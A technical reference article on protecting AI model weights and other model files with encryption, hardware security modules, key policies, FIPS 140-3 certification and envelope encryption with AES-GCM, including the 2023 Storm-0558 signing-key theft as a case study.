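# Key management for AI model artifacts: hardware security modules, key storage and who holds the keys

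## Model files, the keys that protect them and the parties involved

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is stored as a set of computer files. The largest contain the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. Companies copy these files between training clusters, cloud storage and the machines that answer users' requests, and they commonly encrypt them so that someone who steals a disk or intercepts a download cannot read them. Encryption scrambles data using a key, a short secret number, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The secrecy of several terabytes of weights can therefore depend on keeping a 32-byte key secret. Key management covers how organizations create, store, use, replace and destroy keys, and how they decide who may do each.

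### The files worth protecting

A model artifact is any stored file that makes up or adapts a model. The weights are the most valuable, because they are the product of everything that went into training. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. The thief still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and needs to know the model's architecture, which might be inferred from the structure of the weights. The stolen copy runs without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked irretrievably.

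Weights also suit protection by a key because they form a single digital artifact, which a company can encrypt. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how about building models, by contrast, is spread across source code, documents and people, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Encrypting weights keeps nothing secret once their owner has published them for anyone to download, though users still have reason to check that their copy is genuine.

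Checkpoints are snapshots of the weights that engineers save during training so that a run can resume after a failure. A late checkpoint may be worth almost as much as the finished model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (which now publishes as Irregular), is the most detailed public account of how to keep models secret while they run. It warns that insecure backups can defeat all the protection around the running model. Unless training takes place in a protected environment, an unencrypted copy exists before release. One remedy in the paper is to destroy that copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready.

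An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves, such as by making it better at reading contracts. The base model may be public while the adapter captures what a company learned from its own records, so the two files can have different owners and need different keys. The tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model works on, is seldom secret, but tampering with it corrupts every input.

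The serving image is the packaged software that loads the weights and runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat its contents as normally public and insist that it contain none of the model owner's secrets, since anyone who obtains the image can take it apart. But the image still needs protection against alteration, because it handles the decrypted weights and an attacker who adds a few lines of code can make it send them elsewhere.

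Customers add their own files. Prompts and stored outputs, which logs often contain, may include medical notes or unreleased source code. A model that a customer has fine-tuned (trained further on the customer's examples) can reproduce parts of those examples.

### Hashes, encryption and signatures

Four cryptographic tools provide nearly all the protection for model files. The definitions here follow *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of the general guide from the US standards agency NIST.

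A **hash** function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, without using a key. If the function is secure, nobody can feasibly construct a file that yields a chosen value, or find two files that yield the same value. Someone who downloads a terabyte of weights can compute the value, compare it with the published one, and detect even a single changed bit. This check doesn't protect against an attacker who can also replace the published value.

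**Symmetric encryption** uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It is fast enough to be practical for large files, and the usual algorithm is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Some modes of AES also reveal, at decryption, whether anyone has altered the file. The main drawback is that the sender and recipient need the same key, so someone has to transfer it safely between them.

**Public-key encryption** eases that problem with a pair of related keys. The owner shares the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and an attacker can't work out the private key from the public one. Because the method is slow on large amounts of data, a sender normally encrypts the weights with a symmetric key, then encrypts that small key with the recipient's public key.

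A **digital signature** also uses a key pair, but the private key is used first. The signer computes a hash of the file and signs it with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since signing and that the holder of the private key signed it. Signing does not encrypt the file, and a valid signature does not show that the model is good or safe to run. The recipient must also know whose public key it is. A certificate provides this information in a statement that ties a name to a public key and is signed by an authority the recipient already trusts.

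### Keys by purpose

Barker and Barker list 27 types of key. For a model deployment it is enough to group them by purpose.

| Purpose | Key | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting files | Data encryption key (DEK), symmetric | Read every model file or customer record under that key |
| Wrapping other keys | Key encryption key (KEK), usually symmetric | Recover every DEK under it, and so the files |
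| Signing | Private signature key | Pass off an altered model or serving image as genuine |
| Proving a machine's identity | Private authentication key, often built into the hardware | Impersonate a trusted machine and ask for its keys |
| Protecting traffic | Short-lived keys that two machines agree on for one connection | Read or alter what passes over that connection |

Wrapping means encrypting one key with another. It lets an organization store the wrapped DEK next to the encrypted file and focus on protecting the KEK. This arrangement is called envelope encryption. The KEK is usually kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and is designed not to reveal them, or in a key management service (KMS), which performs operations with stored keys for authenticated callers.

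Barker and Barker advise using each key for only one purpose. Sharing a key between two processes can weaken either one, and it increases the damage if the key is stolen. The two uses can also require different key lifetimes. If a company uses one key pair both to receive wrapped keys and to sign releases, it has to keep the private key for as long as any old file depends on it for decryption. But it should also destroy that key once its period of use for signing ends, so that nobody can steal it later and forge releases.

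### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Data at rest sits in storage, data in transit moves across a network, and data in use is in a processor or its memory while a program works on it. Methods for protecting the first two are well established. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends encrypting stored weights, outputs and logs and keeping the keys in an HSM. For data in transit, it recommends Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web pages. It also recommends keeping an archived model and its key apart, so that a single break-in does not expose both.

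Data in use is harder to protect because a model has to compute with its weights. Producing an answer, which engineers call inference, consists largely of multiplying numbers. A layer of a neural network takes a list of input values *x* and a table of weights *W* and computes the product *Wx*. Ordinary encryption turns *W* into bits that look random, and multiplying those bits by *x* gives a meaningless result that no key can turn into *Wx*. The chip therefore needs the unencrypted weights and prompt, and it produces the output in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accordingly treat full access to inputs, outputs and weights as a requirement of the computation.

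Engineers try to keep the readable portion small. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a companion post to the joint paper, describes where that portion would be in a service like Claude. User data must be readable on the server that receives the request and converts it into tokens, and on the server that runs the model, but only the second server needs readable weights. In 2025 the NSA recommended encryption during computation as well as in storage and on the network, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The usual means of encryption during computation is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor isolated by hardware. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a TEE encrypts data before writing it to memory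 and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The plaintext still exists inside the TEE, where the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read it.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data because arithmetic on the encrypted values corresponds to arithmetic on the originals. A server can take an encrypted *x*, combine it with *W*, and return a result that decrypts to exactly or very nearly *Wx*. Pattern Labs and Anthropic dismiss the technique in a footnote as not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference requires.

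That was in June 2025, and the speed has improved since. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, needed 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token input with Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, on one Nvidia H100 processor. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100, and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 processors. Those times cover only reading a prompt of perhaps a hundred words. Each token of the reply needs another pass through the model, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, so the footnote still holds for ordinary services.

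In the system that Fan and colleagues built, the server holds the weights in plaintext, and the encryption hides the customer's prompt. Encrypting the weights too would mean multiplying encrypted values together, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes as especially computationally demanding. It would also raise the question of who should hold the key, because homomorphic encryption usually requires both values to be under the same one. A customer who held that key could decrypt any weights they could obtain, and a model owner who held it could do the same with the customer's prompts.

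### Three parties and what they hide from each other

An inference request typically involves three parties. The infrastructure operator runs the machines, the model provider owns the weights, and the customer supplies the prompts and receives the outputs. (Pattern Labs and Anthropic call them the service provider, the model owner and the data owner.)

The model provider wants to keep the weights and architecture from the customer and the operator. The customer wants to keep prompts and outputs from the model provider and the operator. The operator wants to host the service while assuring the other two that it cannot read what belongs to them. That assurance is hard to give because the operator starts with the most access. Cohere's *Security Model*, documentation from a company that develops and hosts language models, describes the infrastructure provider as able to read anything in a machine's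 memory unless special hardware prevents it.

A system can protect the model without protecting the customer's data, or the reverse. For example, if the operator's front-end server decrypts incoming requests and passes them to a protected environment where the model runs, the weights may be safe from the operator, but the operator can read the prompts. Customers who ask whether a service is "encrypted" need to know where decryption takes place and which company controls that point.

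One organization can have more than one of the three roles. A model provider with its own data centers is also the operator. A hospital that runs a licensed model in its server room is both customer and operator, so the provider has to protect its weights from the organization that physically controls the machine. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may also become a model provider, at least for the adapter.

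### What it means to hold a key

A caller sends a KMS something to decrypt and gets the result back without seeing the KEK. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as "having authorization" replacing "knowing the key" as the condition for decrypting a model. Custody of a key then divides into four powers: storing it, using it, changing the rules for its use, and destroying it.

A model provider can create a KEK in the key service of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and let a second company serve the model from its own AWS account. Amazon stores the key. For the second company's software to unwrap the DEK for the weights, the provider's key policy must allow that company's account to use the key. Under the rules in AWS's *KMS key access and permissions*, the second company must also authorize its software to make the call. The provider's key administrators can change the policy or schedule the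 key for deletion, but under the default policy that the AWS console creates, they cannot use the key to decrypt anything. Even the person who created the key has no rights over it unless a policy or an explicit grant confers those rights.

The power to destroy a key is easy to overlook because using it doesn't reveal any data. Once the last copy of a KEK is gone, the DEKs wrapped only by that key and the files they encrypt are lost, unless someone has kept another copy of the DEKs or the plaintext. A customer can use this to erase records, but a provider whose only copy of a model is encrypted could lose the model. Barker and Barker caution that destroying a key means destroying every copy of it, including backups, archives and printouts.

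An administrator who has permission to edit a key's policy but not to decrypt with the key can edit the policy to gain that permission, unless another control prevents it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore count anyone who can change the decryption policy as someone who can decrypt the weights.

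## How a hardware security module stores and uses keys

Dividing the powers over a key works only if nobody can copy it. Someone with a copy of a model's KEK can unwrap the DEK on a laptop, where no key policy applies. HSMs are designed to prevent this. An HSM is usually a circuit board inside a server or a sealed box in a data center rack, with its own processor, memory and source of random numbers.

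### One key from creation to erasure

When a model provider wants a KEK to protect the DEK for its weights, its administrator can ask the HSM to generate a 256-bit AES key. A circuit inside the module samples physical noise, such as small irregularities in the timing of an oscillator, and checks that the samples have not become stuck or repetitive. The samples seed a generator that produces the key. If the generator's output were predictable, an attacker could guess the key without access to the HSM.

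The module stores the key as an object containing the key's value and attributes that limit its use. Many HSMs offer their functions through PKCS#11, a programming interface that RSA Laboratories published in the 1990s and the standards body OASIS now maintains. Whoever creates a key under PKCS#11 can mark it as sensitive, so that the HSM will not reveal its value in plaintext, and as non-extractable, so that the HSM will not export it even in wrapped (encrypted) form. Nobody can reverse either setting. Other attributes control whether the key can be used to encrypt or decrypt data, sign data, or wrap or unwrap other keys.

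These attributes must be set carefully, because a caller can sometimes combine two permitted commands to do something forbidden. Jolyon Clulow described the classic example in 2003. In it, key A may both wrap other keys and decrypt data, and key B is sensitive but extractable. The caller asks the HSM to wrap B under A, then asks it to decrypt the result with A. The HSM returns B in plaintext. Marking B non-extractable or giving each key only one purpose blocks the attack.

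When the provider's software needs the weights, it asks the HSM to unwrap the DEK:

1. The software opens a session and logs in, with a PIN under PKCS#11 or with account credentials in a cloud service.
2. It looks up the KEK by its label and receives a handle, a number that refers to the key inside the HSM and reveals nothing about its value.
3. It sends the handle and the wrapped DEK, and names the operation it wants.
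4. The HSM checks that the caller's role and the key's attributes permit that operation.
5. The HSM decrypts the DEK in its own memory and replies.

The unwrap command in PKCS#11 leaves the data encryption key (DEK) in the HSM as a new object and returns only a handle to it, while the decrypt command returns the DEK itself. Keeping the DEK inside is safer, but then the HSM has to decrypt the weights too. At one gigabyte a second, that would take almost 17 minutes per terabyte for every server that loads the model. Systems that load large models therefore normally retrieve the DEK and decrypt the weights on the server.

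The HSM, or the service in front of it, also logs who made the request, when, with which key, and whether it succeeded. A log kept by ordinary software is only as trustworthy as the people who run that software. In October 2026, Microsoft announced logging in the hardware itself for one of its HSM services. *Azure Cloud HSM Hardware Audit Logging* (Chawro, 2026) presents this as an additional layer of evidence that customers can use to understand administrative activity and validate records. However, even a perfect log of unwrap requests cannot show what the caller did with the DEK after receiving it.

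A thief might instead steal the HSM and open it. Better-protected modules have sensors to detect this, such as a fine mesh of wires around the circuits that breaks if someone drills through it. When a sensor trips, the module erases its secrets. If all its stored keys are encrypted under one internal master key, it can do this very quickly by erasing only that key. A false alarm also destroys the keys, so organizations keep protected backups.

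### Operators, quorums and partitions

PKCS#11 separates managing the device from using its keys. Only a security officer can initialize the device. The officer also sets the user's first PIN but cannot use the user's private keys. The user, often software, can create and use keys. Commercial HSMs often add an auditor, whose access is limited to the logs.

One dishonest or careless security officer can still do great harm, so many HSMs can require approval from a quorum of *m* of *n* people. A three-of-five rule prevents any two custodians from acting alone and still works if two are unavailable. In one design, custodians sign the proposed command with smart cards, and the HSM executes it after receiving three valid signatures.

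Another design splits a secret, such as the key to a backup, into pieces. Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. To let any three of five custodians recover a secret *s*, the HSM generates random numbers *a* and *b* and gives each custodian a different point on the curve *f(x) = s + ax + bx²*, where the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. Three points determine the curve, and therefore *s*, which is *f*(0). Two custodians learn nothing about *s* by combining their points, because two points are consistent with every possible value of *s*.

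Companies usually require a quorum for rare operations such as changing policies, restoring backups or deleting keys, but let software make routine unwrap requests without one, because a model server that restarts overnight cannot wait for three people to present their smart cards. Under this arrangement, no person reviews the requests that release DEKs.

A large HSM can be divided into partitions, which work like separate HSMs, each with its own keys, users and security officer. Each partition appears to PKCS#11 software as a separate device. The partitions still share a processor and firmware (the software built into the device), so a flaw in the firmware could expose them all.

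### What FIPS 140-3 certifies

Buyers can't easily open an HSM to check that it works as its maker promises. Many rely on FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, which took effect in 2019. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* describes the process. The requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and the tests come from a companion standard. An accredited independent laboratory tests the module and sends its results to a program that the US and Canadian governments run jointly. If the program's reviewers approve the module, they add it to a public database.

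The laboratory assesses 11 areas listed in the NIST abstract of the standard, including physical security, operator roles, firmware, self-tests and key handling. Each area has four levels, and the module's overall level is the lowest it achieves in any area. *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a guide from the security vendor SecureW2, describes a range from basic software-only modules at Level 1 to protection against environmental attacks at Level 4.

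| Level | Physical protection | Check on operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components; the module may be software alone | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering | Confirms the operator's role |
| 3 | A strong enclosure; opening a cover triggers erasure of keys | Identifies the individual operator |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage | Requires more than one proof of identity |

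NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001) set the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. Validations under it moved to a historical list on September 21, 2026, according to *What Is FIPS 140-3?* by Entrust, a company that sells HSMs. This does not mean that anyone has found a flaw in the devices. A validation also covers only particular versions of the hardware and firmware, so installing an urgent security fix can take a device outside its certificate until the new version is validated.

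The laboratory tests only the module. A Level 3 certificate doesn't show whether a company's key policy admits the wrong software, or whether an attacker controls the server that makes the requests. It also doesn't cover every attack on the module. Some attackers recover keys by measuring a chip's power use or radio emissions while it works. NIST published its document on test metrics for defenses against such attacks in March 2020, and in November 2025 the document's page still listed an August 2021 revision as a draft.

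Testers can also miss a flaw in something they do examine. In October 2017, Matus Nemec and colleagues disclosed ROCA, a weakness in a code library from the chipmaker Infineon. Devices with FIPS 140-2 and other security certificates had contained the flaw since at least 2012. The library generated keys for RSA, a public-key method whose private key depends on two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The public key contains their product.

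To find primes quickly, the library tried only numbers of the form *p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M)*. For a common 2,048-bit key, *M* was the product of the first 126 primes. Only *k* and *a* varied, so there were far fewer candidates than there should have been. An attacker could recognize an affected public key almost instantly and then compute the private key from it. The researchers estimated that this would take a single processor core at most about 140 years. An attacker could divide the work among thousands of rented cores for tens of thousands of dollars. Because the attack did not require access to the chip, the chip's defenses against copying keys could not prevent it. The weakness could have affected an RSA key used to sign models or unwrap DEKs, but not an AES key used as a KEK.

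### Five places to keep a key

An HSM is one of several options, and a single deployment often uses more than one.

| Place | Who could copy the key | Who can use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software store | Anyone with full control of the machine | Any program that can read it | Copies are easy to make and hard to notice |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Someone who defeats the chip's protection | Software on that machine | Slow, and tied to one machine |
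| Dedicated HSM | Someone who defeats the module, if the key is non-extractable | Callers the customer authorizes | Cost, and the customer must run it |
| Cloud KMS on shared HSMs | Someone who defeats the modules or the provider's controls | Callers the key policy allows | Reliance on the provider, and a network call for each request |
| HSM chip in each server | Someone who defeats the chip or its firmware | Software with access to the chip | A new design with little public testing |

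A software store may encrypt its keys on disk, but to use them it has to decrypt them in ordinary memory, where an administrator, malware or a crash dump can capture them. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or an equivalent built into the processor, that belongs to one machine. It can be set to release a key only if the machine started with the expected software. Because it is tied to one machine, a TPM is useful for unlocking that server's disk but less useful for a key-encryption key (KEK) that hundreds of servers need.

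Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, offers examples of the next two options. Its Dedicated HSM service, introduced in 2018, used SafeNet Luna devices, while its Key Vault Premium service uses a shared pool. Microsoft moved that pool to adapters from the chip company Marvell that have a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate. Customers can check a key's attributes for the FIPS level of the hardware that holds it. The certificate is public, but customers have to trust Microsoft's service to report the hardware correctly.

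### A chip in every Azure server

If a key stays inside a network HSM, every operation that uses it requires a trip across the network, but releasing the key for speed puts it in the server's memory. To address this, Microsoft designed the Azure Integrated HSM, a chip it first announced in 2024 and intends to put in every new Azure server. TechRadar reported that the chip encrypts, decrypts, signs and verifies locally and keeps its keys isolated from software on the server.

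The chip complements the central services. When Microsoft opened a public preview in September 2025, *Microsoft Azure Introduces Azure Integrated HSM* (simranparkhe, 2025) described the chip as a cache for keys, which holds working copies close to where software uses them. Key Vault and a related service, Managed HSM, still handle policy and manage each key from creation to deletion.

In April 2026 Microsoft claimed that keys in the chip never appear in the memory of the server or of a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the server with others), even while the keys are in use. It said this would eliminate whole classes of key theft and give customers control "enforced by silicon, not policy". The claim about memory is plausible if the chip works as designed. The claim about control goes too far, because somebody still has to set a policy for which software may call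 the chip.

Microsoft also described the chip as "engineered to meet" FIPS 140-3 Level 3, which describes a design goal. A customer who needs a certified module can check whether the public database lists the chip and its firmware version.

Outsiders can check more of this product than of most HSMs. Microsoft has published the firmware code on GitHub, along with the report of an independent audit under a program of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. To check that a particular server runs this code, a customer relies on attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about the firmware and software running on it. That evidence is only as trustworthy as the keys built into the chip, and a cloud customer has no practical way to examine the chip.

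Researchers also need years to find subtle flaws. *The HSM Battle for the Cloud* (Menting, 2026), an analysis for ABI Research, called Microsoft's technology "practically neo-natal" for an HSM. Menting dated its announcement to October 2025, about a year later than Microsoft did, but the technology is new by either date.

On October 13, Russinovich and Dighe (2026) presented open-source technology and collaboration as Microsoft's way to protect keys better in *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security*. Two days later, Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle announced a working group to write an open specification for HSMs inside servers. According to their press release, carried by Design & Reuse as *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group to Standardize Data Center*, they planned a first draft that month and version 1.0 later. A shared specification could let other companies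 build compatible modules and give researchers a common design to test for weaknesses.

The press release also says that today's network HSMs require keys to cross the network or sit in unprotected memory. That is true when a server needs the key itself, as with a DEK for model weights, but not when a KEK or signing key stays in the HSM and only requests and replies cross the network.

A fast enough chip in the server could in principle decrypt a model's weights itself, keeping even the DEK out of ordinary memory. The decrypted weights would still have to leave the chip for the processors that run the model, so they would need separate protection.

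### Misuse by a permitted caller

An attacker who takes over the software that loads a model can send the same unwrap request with the same credentials, and the HSM will return the DEK because it cannot detect the caller's purpose. Even without a takeover, the DEK sits in the server's memory while the software decrypts the weights, and anyone who can read that memory can copy the key. Disabling the KEK stops future unwrapping, but a thief who already has the DEK can still decrypt their copies of the encrypted files without the HSM.

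An HSM limits the damage more when the key is a signing key. An attacker who controls a permitted caller can have the HSM sign a doctored model, but only until someone cuts off the access, and each signature should appear in the log. Each program that shares a server with the caller can therefore add to the risk. Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads*, from November 2026, notes that a signing service often shares its server with logging tools and web routers that never need its key. An attacker who breaks into one of them may be able to reach the signing service and make requests in its name.

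An attack on Microsoft in 2023 shows how much worse it is to lose a signing key altogether. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, obtained a token-signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Tokens are digital passes that show that a user has logged in, and the key let the group forge them for other people's email accounts. The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

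The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it open business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing its consumer signing keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It also had no automatic alert to warn staff about the age of active keys.

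Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that the most likely source was a crash dump (a snapshot of memory saved when a system fails) that had ended up on its corporate network. It had not found a crash dump that contained the key. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that this account was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024. When the Board's review ended, Microsoft was still investigating 46 hypotheses.

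The Board lists storing keys in HSMs or similar isolated systems among the best practices it found at cloud providers. If the key did leak through a crash dump, storing it in an HSM as non-extractable would probably have prevented the theft, because the key would never have been in the signing software's memory. The Board's findings do not support a firmer conclusion. An HSM would not have fixed the flaw in the token checks or retired the seven-year-old key.

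An HSM's log would not have exposed the forgeries either, because a thief with a copy of the key signs tokens outside the HSM. The State Department discovered the intrusion through a log of mailbox access, which was available only to customers who paid for a premium service. According to the Board, Google records the credentials it issues in a database where it can, so that it can reject one it never issued even if the signature is valid. A company that signs models could do something similar by publishing a list of its genuine releases.

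### Government advice on keys for weights

In April 2024, the US NSA and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with partners in four other countries, issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It is aimed at owners of US national security systems and at defense companies that run AI models developed by someone else. The guidance advises organizations to keep encryption keys in an HSM, limit access to weights to a few privileged users under two-person control, and delete keys irretrievably at the end of any process that exposes models or data (NSA, 2024).

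They also suggest isolating the weights themselves in a protected vault, a highly restricted part of the network or an HSM. HSMs have room for keys but not for terabytes of weights, so the last option is hard to take literally for a large model. In practice, it means using envelope encryption and keeping only the key-encryption key in the HSM. The advice does not specify a FIPS level or whether the cloud company, the model provider or the customer should control the HSM.

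In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and several partners published *AI Data Security*, which covers the data that organizations use to train and run AI systems. It recommends storage devices that comply with FIPS 140-3 and suggests that organizations choose the security level based on their own risk assessment.

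## Encrypting and signing model files

Key services accept only small inputs, so a model provider encrypts its weights with its own software and sends the service only the data encryption key (DEK). Encryption doesn't show who made the weights, so providers also sign their releases.

### Why a key service does not encrypt the weights

Amazon's KMS accepts at most 4,096 bytes per call, according to *Encrypt*, AWS's reference page for the command. AWS's guide to the service's internals explains that AWS capped the input because it designed KMS for fast operations on HSMs. Google allows 64 KiB (65,536 bytes). Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* similarly explains that Google built its service to manage KEKs.

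The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, take up 2 terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes). Encrypting them in 4,096-byte pieces would take about 488 million calls to Amazon's KMS, and every server that loaded the model would need the same number of calls to decrypt them.

AWS's *Request quotas* lists the default limits on symmetric operations per second for each account: 100,000 in three regions, 20,000 in six others and 10,000 elsewhere. Loading the model once would take 81 minutes at the highest rate and more than 13 hours at the lowest. If the KEK is in a custom key store, which connects KMS to the customer's own HSMs, the limit is 1,800 per second and AWS does not raise it. Loading would then take more than three days. All the software in an account shares its regional quota, so a second server loading the model at the same time would double the loading time.

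With envelope encryption, a server makes only one call, to unwrap the DEK, so ten thousand servers could restart in the same second without exceeding even the lowest standard quota. When a hosting company uses a key in the model provider's account, AWS counts the calls against the hosting company's quota, so a busy host cannot use up the provider's quota.

### Envelope encryption step by step

To encrypt a release, the provider's software does the following:

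1. It obtains a new random 256-bit DEK. It can generate the DEK itself or ask the KMS for one. The command in AWS's *GenerateDataKey* returns the DEK in two forms, plaintext and wrapped, which makes step 3 unnecessary.
2. It encrypts the weights: *C = Enc(DEK, weights)*.
3. It sends the DEK to the KMS, which wraps it: *W = Wrap(KEK, DEK)*.
4. It stores *C* and *W* together and erases the plaintext DEK.

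To load the model, a server asks the KMS for *DEK = Unwrap(KEK, W)* and then computes *weights = Dec(DEK, C)*.

An attacker who copies both *C* and *W* cannot read the weights without access to the KEK. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore accept keeping encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, which is less protected than the environment that decrypts them. The provider must back up *W* as carefully as *C*, because losing every copy of *W* makes the file unreadable.

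One key-encryption key (KEK) can wrap a separate data-encryption key (DEK) for each release. The key management service has few keys to manage, and a thief who steals one DEK can decrypt only one release. The provider can also replace the KEK by rewrapping the 32-byte DEKs, without re-encrypting terabytes of weights.

AWS lets the caller attach labels to *W*, such as the model's name and version. These labels are called an encryption context, and KMS unwraps the DEK only if the caller supplies exactly the same ones. AWS warns that the labels can appear in plaintext in logs, so they should not include the name of an unannounced model.

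Some projects package encrypted weights as container images, the format that companies use to distribute server software. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an experimental system in which the provider encrypts and signs the image before publishing it, and releases the decryption key only after checking the machine that will run the model. An image consists of layers, so a provider can encrypt the layers that hold the weights and leave public software readable. For a confidential deployment, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists a tool called cosign to sign the image and another called ocicrypt to encrypt the model layers.

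### Splitting a two-terabyte model

The most widely used method for step 2 is AES-GCM, short for Galois/Counter Mode, which encrypts data and also detects alteration. The governing US standard is NIST's SP 800-38D, by Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. AES-GCM takes four inputs and produces two outputs:

*(C, T) = AES-GCM(K, N, A, P)*

*K* is the key, here the DEK, and *P* is the plaintext. *N* is a nonce, a value that the software must never use twice with the same key. *A* is associated data, which AES-GCM protects from alteration but does not encrypt. The outputs are the ciphertext *C* and a tag *T*, usually 16 bytes long. During decryption, the software recomputes the tag and returns an error if it does not match *T*.

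AES-GCM works on blocks of 16 bytes. It numbers the blocks with a counter, encrypts the nonce and counter together with AES, and combines the result with the plaintext:

*Cⱼ = Pⱼ ⊕ AES(K, N ‖ j + 1)*

The symbol ‖ joins two values end to end. The symbol ⊕ (XOR) flips the bits of one value where the other has a 1, so applying the same value again restores the original.

The 32-bit counter would start repeating after about 4.3 billion blocks, so Dworkin limits each message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits, or 32 bytes less than 64 GiB (about 68.7 billion bytes). Encrypting the 2 TB model therefore takes at least 30 messages.

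Much smaller messages are more practical. Software should not use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, so a 64 GiB message would force the server to hold 64 GiB of unchecked weights. Splitting the model into chunks of 64 MiB (about 67 million bytes) produces 29,803 messages, each with its own nonce and tag. Many processor cores can decrypt the chunks in parallel, and a server that runs only some of the model's layers can fetch only the chunks it needs. If a chunk arrives damaged, the server can download only that one again.

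A 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag for every chunk add less than a megabyte in total. Very small chunks add more overhead. The AWS Encryption SDK, Amazon's library for encrypting data outside KMS, uses 4 KB chunks by default, which would split the model into 488 million chunks and add about 7.8 gigabytes in tags alone.

Longer messages also make a forged tag slightly easier to guess. According to Dworkin, the best attack known succeeds with probability about *n*/2ᵗ, where *n* is the number of blocks and *t* is the tag's length in bits. For a 64 MiB chunk with a 128-bit tag, that is about 2⁻¹⁰⁶ per attempt, which is too small to matter.

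### Nonces and the limits on one key

If software encrypts two chunks, *P* and *P′*, with the same key and nonce, the AES outputs cancel when an attacker combines the ciphertexts:

*C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′*

If two chunks are encrypted with the same key and nonce, anyone who knows one chunk can calculate the other. Suppose a company encrypts a public base model and its own fine-tuned version under the same data encryption key (DEK), and creates the nonces by numbering each model's chunks from zero. An attacker who copies both ciphertexts can download the public model and compute the private weights without any key. Reusing a nonce is also likely to reveal the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which lets an attacker forge chunks. Dworkin calls the uniqueness of nonces almost as important as the secrecy of the key.

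Software can choose 96-bit nonces at random or generate them with a counter. For random nonces, Dworkin sets a limit of 2³² encryptions per key, which keeps the chance of any repeat below one in 4.3 billion. At 29,803 chunks per copy, one DEK could encrypt the full 2 TB model about 144,000 times. Loading the model does not count toward this limit, because decryption can safely reuse the stored nonces.

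The 2³² limit does not apply if every nonce is 96 bits long and comes from a counter that never repeats. But nonces will repeat if a machine restarts its counter from zero after a crash, or if two machines share a key and both count from zero. Dworkin suggests using the first 32 bits of the nonce to identify the machine and the other 64 as the counter. After a power failure, the machine must continue past the last value it used or obtain a new key. The simplest way to prevent repetition across files is to use a new DEK every time the provider encrypts a model.

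A separate limit concerns the total amount of data under one key. AES never produces the same output for two different inputs, whereas truly random blocks would occasionally repeat. With enough data, an attacker could notice the missing repeats and distinguish the ciphertext from random noise. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, a draft from an internet standards research group, give this bound on the attacker's advantage (roughly, the chance of telling the two apart) for a single key:

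*advantage ≤ (s + q + 1)² / 2¹²⁹*

Here *s* is the number of blocks and *q* is the number of messages. One copy of the 2 TB model has 125 billion blocks, which gives the following results.

| Limit on one DEK | Full encryptions of the 2 TB model |
|---|---|
| 2³² messages with random nonces | About 144,000 |
| Advantage of at most 2⁻³² | About 3,200 |
| Advantage of at most 2⁻⁶⁰, the target for TLS | Fewer than one |

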